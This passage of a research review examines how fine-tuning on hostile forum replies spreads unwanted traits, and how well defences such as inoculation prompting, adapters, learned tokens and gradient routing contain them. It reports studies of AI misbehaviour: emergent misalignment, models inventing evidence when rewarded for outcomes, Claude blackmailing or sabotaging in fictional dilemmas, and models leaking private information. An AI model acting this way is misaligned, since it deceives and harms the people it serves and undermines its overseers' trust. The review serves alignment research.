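| Persuasiveness, if the mean prompt doesn't affect it | 30 | 60 | 30 | +24 | 54 |
| Persuasiveness, if the mean prompt raises it | 30 | 60 | 55 | +4 | 34 |

Without inoculation, fine-tuning would raise harassment to 40 and persuasiveness to 60. In the first two rows, inoculation prevents most of the harassment and keeps most of the persuasiveness. In the last row, asking for a mean reply also makes the model argue more persuasively, so the model learns little about arguing from training, and most of the gain disappears when the prompt is removed.

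The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two traits and found that inoculating against one trait could leave the other largely intact or suppress it too. When they wanted playful replies but not brief ones, inoculation against brevity kept almost all the playfulness. When they wanted empathy but not playfulness, inoculation against playfulness suppressed both, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. Across 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was close to 1.

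Before training, a developer could check for this problem on Change My View by testing whether the model's arguments become more persuasive when it is asked to be mean.

The formula also suggests that inoculating against hostility can't stop weak training arguments from making a strong model less persuasive. In the replication by Riché and Warncke, an instruction-tuned Qwen model scored almost 80 out of 100 for persuasiveness, and the forum replies scored about 18. If the mean prompt left the model at 80, the change would be 0.8 × (18 − 80), a loss of about 50 points. To prevent that, the developer would have to ask for a bad argument as well as a mean one.

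The formula predicts the size of an effect less reliably. The small Qwen model's harassment score stayed below 0.2 even when asked for abuse, while the training replies averaged 0.362. With k near 1, its score should have risen by more than 0.16 after inoculation. But even after plain fine-tuning, its total score was only about 0.1, so the training evidently stopped long before the model matched the data.

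### Does any fixed prompt have this effect?

If a sentence appears in every training example but never in use, the model might learn to argue and insult only when it sees that sentence, whatever the sentence says. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization and argue that it accounts for part of what inoculation prompting appears to achieve. In the formula, a request for hostility should work by raising E for hostility alone, while an irrelevant sentence can only work by lowering k, which suppresses good and bad traits alike. With a k of 0.1, the model in the second row of the table would gain only 3 points of persuasiveness, and it would be civil because almost nothing it learned had carried over.

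Researchers repeated seven published experiments with two additional kinds of training prompt. One kind was irrelevant text, such as a fact about honey. The other consisted of thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that no single sentence could become a cue.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reply in playful French but wanted it to keep only the French. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits. Rewording the prompt restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, but in most of the other experiments, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in most experiments, but in one they made the traits carry over better.

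On Change My View, toxicity was highest when the training prompt had no added instruction or had the same instruction as the test prompt. Irrelevant, inoculating and reworded prompts all reduced toxicity, and inoculating prompts reduced it most on average. Riché and Warncke consider this moderate evidence that irrelevant prompts suppress traits on this task, but call the effect of rewording inconclusive. They trained only one model for each condition. They do not claim the whole effect is an artefact, and they think inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait.

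Other experiments support that view. On the same forum data, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts about hostility worked better on average than unrelated ones over five runs. Grant and colleagues found that random sentences left 97% of the evil behaviour that appeared without any defence, and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts that asked for flattery left 66% on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts.

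But Grant and colleagues also found signs of conditionalization. After inoculation, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the training. When they wrote all the evil replies in capital letters, a single fixed inoculation prompt removed nearly all the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Drawing at random from three prompts removed less of the evil behaviour but let the model partly learn to write in capitals. The evil score was 31.5, compared with 91.9 without inoculation, and 54.8% of the text was in capitals, compared with 99.4%.

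The request itself probably accounts for much of the suppression, and the fixed wording adds some that also affects the wanted trait. Nobody has measured how much each contributes on Change My View. The distinction matters to developers because suppression from the fixed wording can make a model look safer in a test than it will be in use.

### Suppressed traits can return

A model that has learned to be hostile only in certain contexts can become hostile again when a conversation resembles them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models trained on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too. Inoculation prompting largely prevented this wider misbehaviour in ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour returned under some prompts that resembled the training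 instruction, including harmless ones and ones with the opposite meaning.

Diluting the bad data with good data had a similar weakness. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in ordinary tests, but it gave them 22.3% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding examples. A developer who mixes a few hostile forum replies into a large civil dataset could therefore miss their effect by testing only ordinary conversations.

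Models gave fewer misaligned answers when they trained on their own replies. Under the original training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including the reasoning that preceded each reply also helped. Two other models became more misaligned as the training replies became less like their own writing. Forum replies by people are unlike most models' writing, so training on them may cause more misalignment.

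It is also hard to predict which prompts will bring a trait back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared each test prompt with the training context in two ways. Similarity between the model's internal states correlated with the return of misaligned behaviour at 0.89 in a smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one, while similarity between the texts correlated at 0.67 and 0.51. These correlations don't show that similar internal states cause the behaviour to return, but they suggest that a developer can't find all the risky prompts by looking for suspicious wording.

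When Wichers and colleagues asked their inoculated model to be mean, its responses scored low for harassment. This is reassuring, but they tested only one such request. Most of the evidence on whether hidden behaviour can return concerns broad misbehaviour rather than rudeness, which might follow a different pattern.

### Adding civil examples

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model the wanted behaviour without a request for the unwanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add such examples in a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. For forum replies, it would work like this:

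1. The developer finds a small set of replies that argue well and are clearly civil, perhaps 5% of the data.
2. The developer repeats them until they fill 25% of the training positions, so the model sees each one about five times.
3. Each civil reply gets one of many varied prompts, including neutral instructions, irrelevant statements and instructions not to be mean.
4. All the other replies get the inoculation prompt.

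Across six experiments with other pairs of traits, the method left less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples accounted for part of the benefit, but the method still did better than ordinary inoculation with the same repetition, so the varied prompts also helped.

Mistakenly putting bad replies among the clean ones brought back much more of the unwanted trait than putting clean replies under the inoculation prompt, which did little harm. This could be a problem for hostility, because toxicity classifiers often miss veiled insults. A developer using one would do better to count only the most clearly civil replies as clean, even if that leaves very few.

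Africa and Holmes compared ordinary and stratified inoculation on dangerous advice about extreme sports, where the wanted trait was including some history of the sport. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen included it in 89.7% of answers. Ordinary inoculation cut this to 19.3%, while stratified inoculation raised it to 96.2% and also left the advice less dangerous.

### When a model refuses the request

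Inoculation relies on a prompt that draws out the unwanted trait, so it may fail if the model refuses. Before training, Gemma largely resisted requests to be mean, so using such a request during training might do little to keep it from learning hostility.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a set of LoRA matrices. They first train these matrices on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then attach them to the model, keep them fixed, and train a second set on the mixed data. Because the first set already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second set to learn it. Finally, they discard the first set and keep the second.

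In one test, the researchers tried to teach a model to write in capitals using data that also contained hate speech. The model had safety training and refused to produce hate speech on request. Inoculation prompting did not suppress the hate speech after training, but the adapters did.

The adapters can also remove the wanted trait. In the extreme-sports experiment by Africa and Holmes, models trained with the basic version included history in only 1% to 6% of their answers. Riché and colleagues found that versions with adjustable strength keep more of the wanted trait but generally suppress less of the unwanted one. Neither paper reports a test of adapters on Change My View replies.

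### Learned tokens and gradient routing

Any user can type an inoculation prompt written in plain English, so Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token that has no written form. They keep the rest of the model fixed and train the token to represent the unwanted trait, using about 1,000 pairs of answers in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. During fine-tuning, they use the token as the system prompt for the bad examples and give the clean examples ordinary prompts. They delete the token before anyone uses the model.

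Deleting the token hides the trait but doesn't erase it, since the trait returned when the researchers put the token back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that introduces the token earlier in training, and found that prompts with related cues still increased misaligned behaviour.

Gradient routing is meant to remove the hostility itself. Africa and Holmes tested a version called GRAFT, which adds two sets of trainable weights to the model. Hostile examples change only one set, while civil examples change both. After training, the developer deletes the set that the hostile examples changed.

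### Results for three larger models

Africa and Holmes tested these methods on the three models that had become hostile after plain fine-tuning on forum replies. The table gives harassment scores from 0 to 100, averaged over system prompts with no request for hostility.

| Training method | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.7 | 22.8 | 8.8 |
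| Stratified inoculation | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Stratified inoculation with more civil examples | 17.2 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Learned token | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Gradient routing | 3.8 | 0.4 (incoherent) | 4.5 |

On the forum task, both kinds of inoculation reduced hostility by about a tenth to a third in Qwen and Gemma but more than doubled it in OLMo. But stratified inoculation cut Qwen's danger score from 89 to 14 on the extreme sports task. The methods can work well, so something about the forum task must be different.

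OLMo's rise may be another case of conditionalization. Its score after plain fine-tuning may be low only because its hostility was tied mainly to the training prompt. Both inoculation methods trained OLMo with varied prompts, which could have spread the forum style to all those prompts. The researchers do not test this. Separate OLMo scores for each system prompt would help.

For this task, the learned token's training data paired each toxic human reply with a civil version written by a language model. The two versions differed in style as well as hostility, and Africa and Holmes suspect that the token never separated hostility from style. When asked to name the behaviour in a toxic reply, the models produced the token correctly only 44% of the time.

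The methods differed more when the researchers asked for a mean reply:

| Version of the model | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 13 | 65 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.2 | 59.2 | 81.8 |
| Stratified inoculation | 25.4 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| Learned token | 50.0 | 54.2 | 40.6 |
| Gradient routing | 4.4 | 0.4 (incoherent) | 4.8 |

After stratified inoculation, Qwen and OLMo were less than half as abusive on request as the original models. A plausible reason is that the training replies were milder than what these models had written when asked to be mean, so training with the same request taught them to respond more mildly. Gemma lost much of its resistance to such requests with either kind of inoculation. The learned token did particularly badly here, although it is meant to prevent users from eliciting the unwanted trait.

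Gradient routing reduced hostility most, but Gemma's score of 0.4 is meaningless because the model wrote nonsense once the researchers deleted the extra weights. At least one of the three Qwen runs was also incoherent in over half its replies. On average, about 60% of replies from Qwen and OLMo were coherent, still roughly twice the share with the learned token. On other tasks, gradient routing broke down in two more combinations of task and model.

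Its low scores may also come more from the civil examples than from the routing. The hostile replies changed only the weights that the researchers later deleted, so the remaining weights were trained mainly on civil replies. A developer might get much the same result by discarding the hostile replies and training on the civil ones alone. Gradient routing would be worth the extra work only if the model also kept some of the arguing skill it learned from the hostile replies, which is impossible to judge from this experiment because the model's persuasiveness collapsed.

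## Why does targeted training change properties it was not aimed at?

Several models became more toxic after training on harmless instructions, and the prosecutors in the simulated courtroom learned to invent evidence although nobody had shown them how. Methods such as inoculation prompting are based on the assumption that a model becomes hostile by copying the hostility in its training examples, but copying can't explain these cases. Researchers have three other explanations. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, shift the model towards the kind of character that would have written the examples, or reward a result no matter how the model achieves it. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

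### Copying everything in the examples

SFT raises the probability of every token in the example replies, so a model tends to learn traits in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose 30% of the training replies end with an insult, and the prompt gives no clue as to which ones. If the model gives an insult a probability q, its average error on this one choice is

−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.3. A model that starts at 0.02 has an error of 1.19 and can cut it to 0.61 by insulting three people in ten. It makes no difference whether the insults helped anyone's argument.

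Training should therefore move each trait towards its level in the data, whether the trait starts above or below that level. Churina and Jaidka's results fit this well, since all three of their fine-tuned models ended up close to the average toxicity of the posts they were trained on. The counterspeech model also fits, since its replies stopped including requests to behave differently after it was trained on 500 answers that mostly lacked them.

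Copying does not easily explain traits that the training examples lack. Gemma-2B became more toxic after training on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and it could have copied that extra toxicity only if Dolly contained a good deal of hidden hostility.

### Overwriting what the model learned before

A model uses the same weights for everything it does. When new training changes them, nothing in the new loss protects what earlier training put there, whether that is a habit of politeness or a knack for clear argument. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for the damage. If Δ is the change in the weights, and H describes how sharply the loss on the old task curves around its minimum, then

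increase in the old loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 10 raises the old loss by 0.05. The same move along a direction with a curvature of 40 raises it by 0.2. Later training can therefore move the model out of a sharp minimum more easily than out of a flat one.

The researchers trained the pretrained-only Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one after the other. Each pair combined one of three general question-answering tasks with one of three safety tasks, such as labelling statements as toxic. Across the nine pairs, training on the second task lowered accuracy on the first by an average of 17.9 percentage points when the safety task came first, but by only 3.8 points when the general task did. Two of the safety tasks also had markedly sharper minima than the general ones, as would be expected from the approximation.

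This forgetting is weaker evidence about civility than it looks. In the two safety tasks that the model forgot most, it only had to choose an answer, and some of the loss may come from learning a new answer format. In the third task, the model wrote its own replies after a conversation had gone wrong, and a classifier judged whether they were toxic. Later training lowered its score on that task by between 0.8 and 4.4 points.

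Two results suggest that overwriting of safety training is not the main cause of side effects. Overwriting should at most return a fine-tuned model to how it behaved before its safety training. Two of the models trained on Dolly did roughly that, but Gemma-2B became more toxic than its pretrained-only version. Steady forgetting should also have made harmful replies more common after the second pass through the data, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw them become rarer again.

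### Taking on a character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

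Copying can't easily explain this, because the training examples contain no dictators and the harmless version has almost the same tokens. One explanation is that training works a little like inference about an author. In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is writing as a careful programmer rather than a malicious one. If a malicious programmer is three times as likely to write each piece of unexplained insecure code, five pieces multiply the odds of malice by 3⁵, or 243, which makes them about 2.5 to 1 in favor of malice. If the code is for a security course, both programmers are equally likely to write it, so the odds don't change. A malicious programmer may well have objectionable views on other subjects too, which could explain why the model expresses them.

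By the same reasoning, the invented reply about library fees suggests a clever and contemptuous writer. A model trained on thousands of such replies should also be contemptuous when someone asks for a soup recipe. It should be less so if the training prompts give an innocent reason for the rudeness. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting the rudeness, since insults written on request reveal little about the writer's character.

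Researchers look for these characters in a model's activations. A persona vector is a direction along which the activations differ depending on whether the model is displaying a trait. The evil and flattery directions that Chang and colleagues used for steering are persona vectors. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that called the speaker cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. The directions found in four unrelated domains overlapped far more than random directions would (a score of 0.51, compared with 0.0008).

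Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation h means replacing h with h − (v · h)v. Fine-tuning made 27.7% of a model's answers misaligned, but the rate fell to zero when Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout the run. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are the best evidence that a character already present in the model can produce the side effect. But removing the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed safe partly because it learned very little.

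One of Nadaf's own results counts against the character explanation. The model gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Under the character explanation, the educational purpose should have lowered the rate. All the rates are small and come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, but the comparison between these two kinds of training is what made the explanation attractive in the first place.

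Other studies suggest that there is more than one character, or that parts of a character can change separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly identical overall rates can differ considerably in which kinds they show. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also varied across questions. They could partly predict a model's alignment score on a question from its activations before the narrow training, so the starting model seems to influence where misalignment appears.

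*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives clearer evidence that honesty is separate from a model's other aligned behaviour. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty then raised its honesty score to between 75% and 79%, well above where it had started, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned. If honesty and the other aligned behaviour belonged to one character, raising honesty above its original level should have removed most of the misaligned answers.

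### Rewarding the outcome

Training that rewards an outcome strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. The fabricated evidence in the simulated courtroom is the clearest example. As training continues, side effects should grow if they raise the reward and shrink if they lower it. Rewarding persuasion should therefore make a model insulting only if insults persuade, and personal attacks seem to do little to help a reply win a delta.

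Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) provide a rough test in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, where they measured the same models before SFT, after it, and after further training on human preferences. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, plus Llama-7B, and about 100,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies from an Anthropic dataset. After SFT on the preferred replies, they trained one version of each model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is reinforcement learning with a reward model, and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model.

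| Property | Change over the whole training | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No clear change | Slightly up in SFT, then down |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Wrong actions that the model failed to call immoral | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then further gains |
| Correct answers on a truthfulness test | Down by 25% on average | SFT |
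| Leaks of private information | Up by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |

Reward does not easily explain the increase in bias or the loss of truthfulness, because most of both came from SFT, before the models had received any reward. It explains only the leaks of private information well. In the leak test, a user tells the model something private, stresses that it must stay private, and then asks for it. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju think the comparisons taught the models to go along with the latest request.

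The small changes in toxicity could all be chance, but they go in the directions one would expect from the training data. Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred replies above 0.5, so the model had some toxic replies to copy during SFT. It scored 8.6% of the rejected replies above 0.5, so training the model to favour the preferred replies over the rejected ones should have lowered toxicity again.

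A simpler explanation for three of the five results may be that the models learned to say yes. In the bias test, saying yes meant agreeing with a stereotype. The ethics test described 983 wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so yes was always correct. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for bias, and it would probably also reveal secrets. The researchers suggest that agreeableness explains the increase in bias, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test, for which the correct answer is no, would show whether the improvement is real.

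To trace the changes to individual training examples, the researchers estimated how the loss on a test reply would change if one example counted for slightly more:

influence = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example).

Each g is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and H is again the curvature. A negative influence means that training on the example also makes the test reply more probable. The researchers then reversed the sign and scaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, so a positive score marks an example that pushed the model in the direction it moved.

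The researchers also checked the scores of examples that looked harmful, and these mostly matched expectations. In one example, somebody asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the preferred reply begins by granting that some stereotypes are well-founded. In another, the preferred reply recommends malware to a would-be identity thief. Average scores were low, at no more than 0.124 in the two largest models, which the researchers take as a sign that a few examples caused most of the effect. The scores are approximations, so removing the suspect examples and training again would be a more convincing test.

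### The data or the objective?

The side effects of training seem to depend partly on the training objective (the quantity that training tries to lower), which should matter little if models simply copied their data. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on harmless data about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They measured skill, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), and how far the model endorsed statements typical of narcissists, manipulators and psychopaths. They conclude that the objective has little effect on safety in short training runs but becomes a main influence on it in longer ones.

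Their jailbreak averages do not strongly support this. Averaged across all training lengths, 8.5% of jailbreaks worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT on mathematics, fewer than after four of the other five objectives. On the other three datasets, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the margins of error overlapped. These averages do not show that SFT is unusually risky, though they can hide a difference that appears only late in training.

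The personality tests show a clearer difference. After long training on mathematics, SFT had made the model endorse more of the dark traits, while two objectives caused no significant change. One of these, called ORPO, combines SFT with comparisons between safe and unsafe replies, so the model saw different data as well as a different objective. The other is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same examples as SFT and adds a penalty for departing from the original model:

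loss = SFT loss + λ × D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's.

The researchers set λ to only 0.001. If the probability of an insult rose from 1% to 10%, D would be about 0.14 and the penalty about 0.00014. By comparison, a token that the model gives a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the ordinary loss. It is surprising that such a small penalty made a visible difference, and other researchers should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

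If this result holds up, it favours overwriting over the other explanations. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems contain no narcissism to copy, and they hardly suggest a narcissistic author. A penalty for moving away from the original model should also help if the problem is that training moves it too far. Inoculation prompting, which changes what the examples imply about their author, did no better than SFT on these traits. But Vennemeyer and colleagues trained only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether the objective matters more than the data. Scores on standard tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness stayed largely stable under most of the objectives.

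### Safety training that spreads too little

Lindsey (2026) describes the opposite problem in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey now gives anticipating how training will affect a model as one reason for the team's work on model internals.

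In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to get its way. It misbehaved 22% of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always resisted the temptation, the rate fell only to 15%. This is evidence against the copying explanation, because every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation.

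Training worked much better when the replies also discussed the ethics of the choice. The rate then fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Another dataset was even more efficient. In it, the user faces an ethical problem, rather than the AI, and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles.

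The character explanation can account for this. An AI that doesn't blackmail anyone may have overlooked the opportunity, but one that explains why blackmail is wrong would presumably also refuse to frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character.

An appendix reports that telling the model during training to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, and then showing it well-behaved replies, reduced misbehaviour further. This amounts to inoculation in reverse, and the formula for inoculation predicts the result because the instruction widens the gap between what the model would have done and what the examples show.

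Kutasov and colleagues now think the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in the model's safety training, rather than reward training that accidentally encouraged it. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no cases where the model acted on its own with software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AIs. In later experiments, misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. A reward for some other outcome could still do damage, and the researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

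The effects of narrow safety training sometimes extend beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce, one at a time, ten faults including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced their target fault on a test the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations, and largely preserved the model's general ability. The agents had to improve scores on several safety tests at once while preserving that ability, which probably ruled out methods that only taught the model to pass one test.
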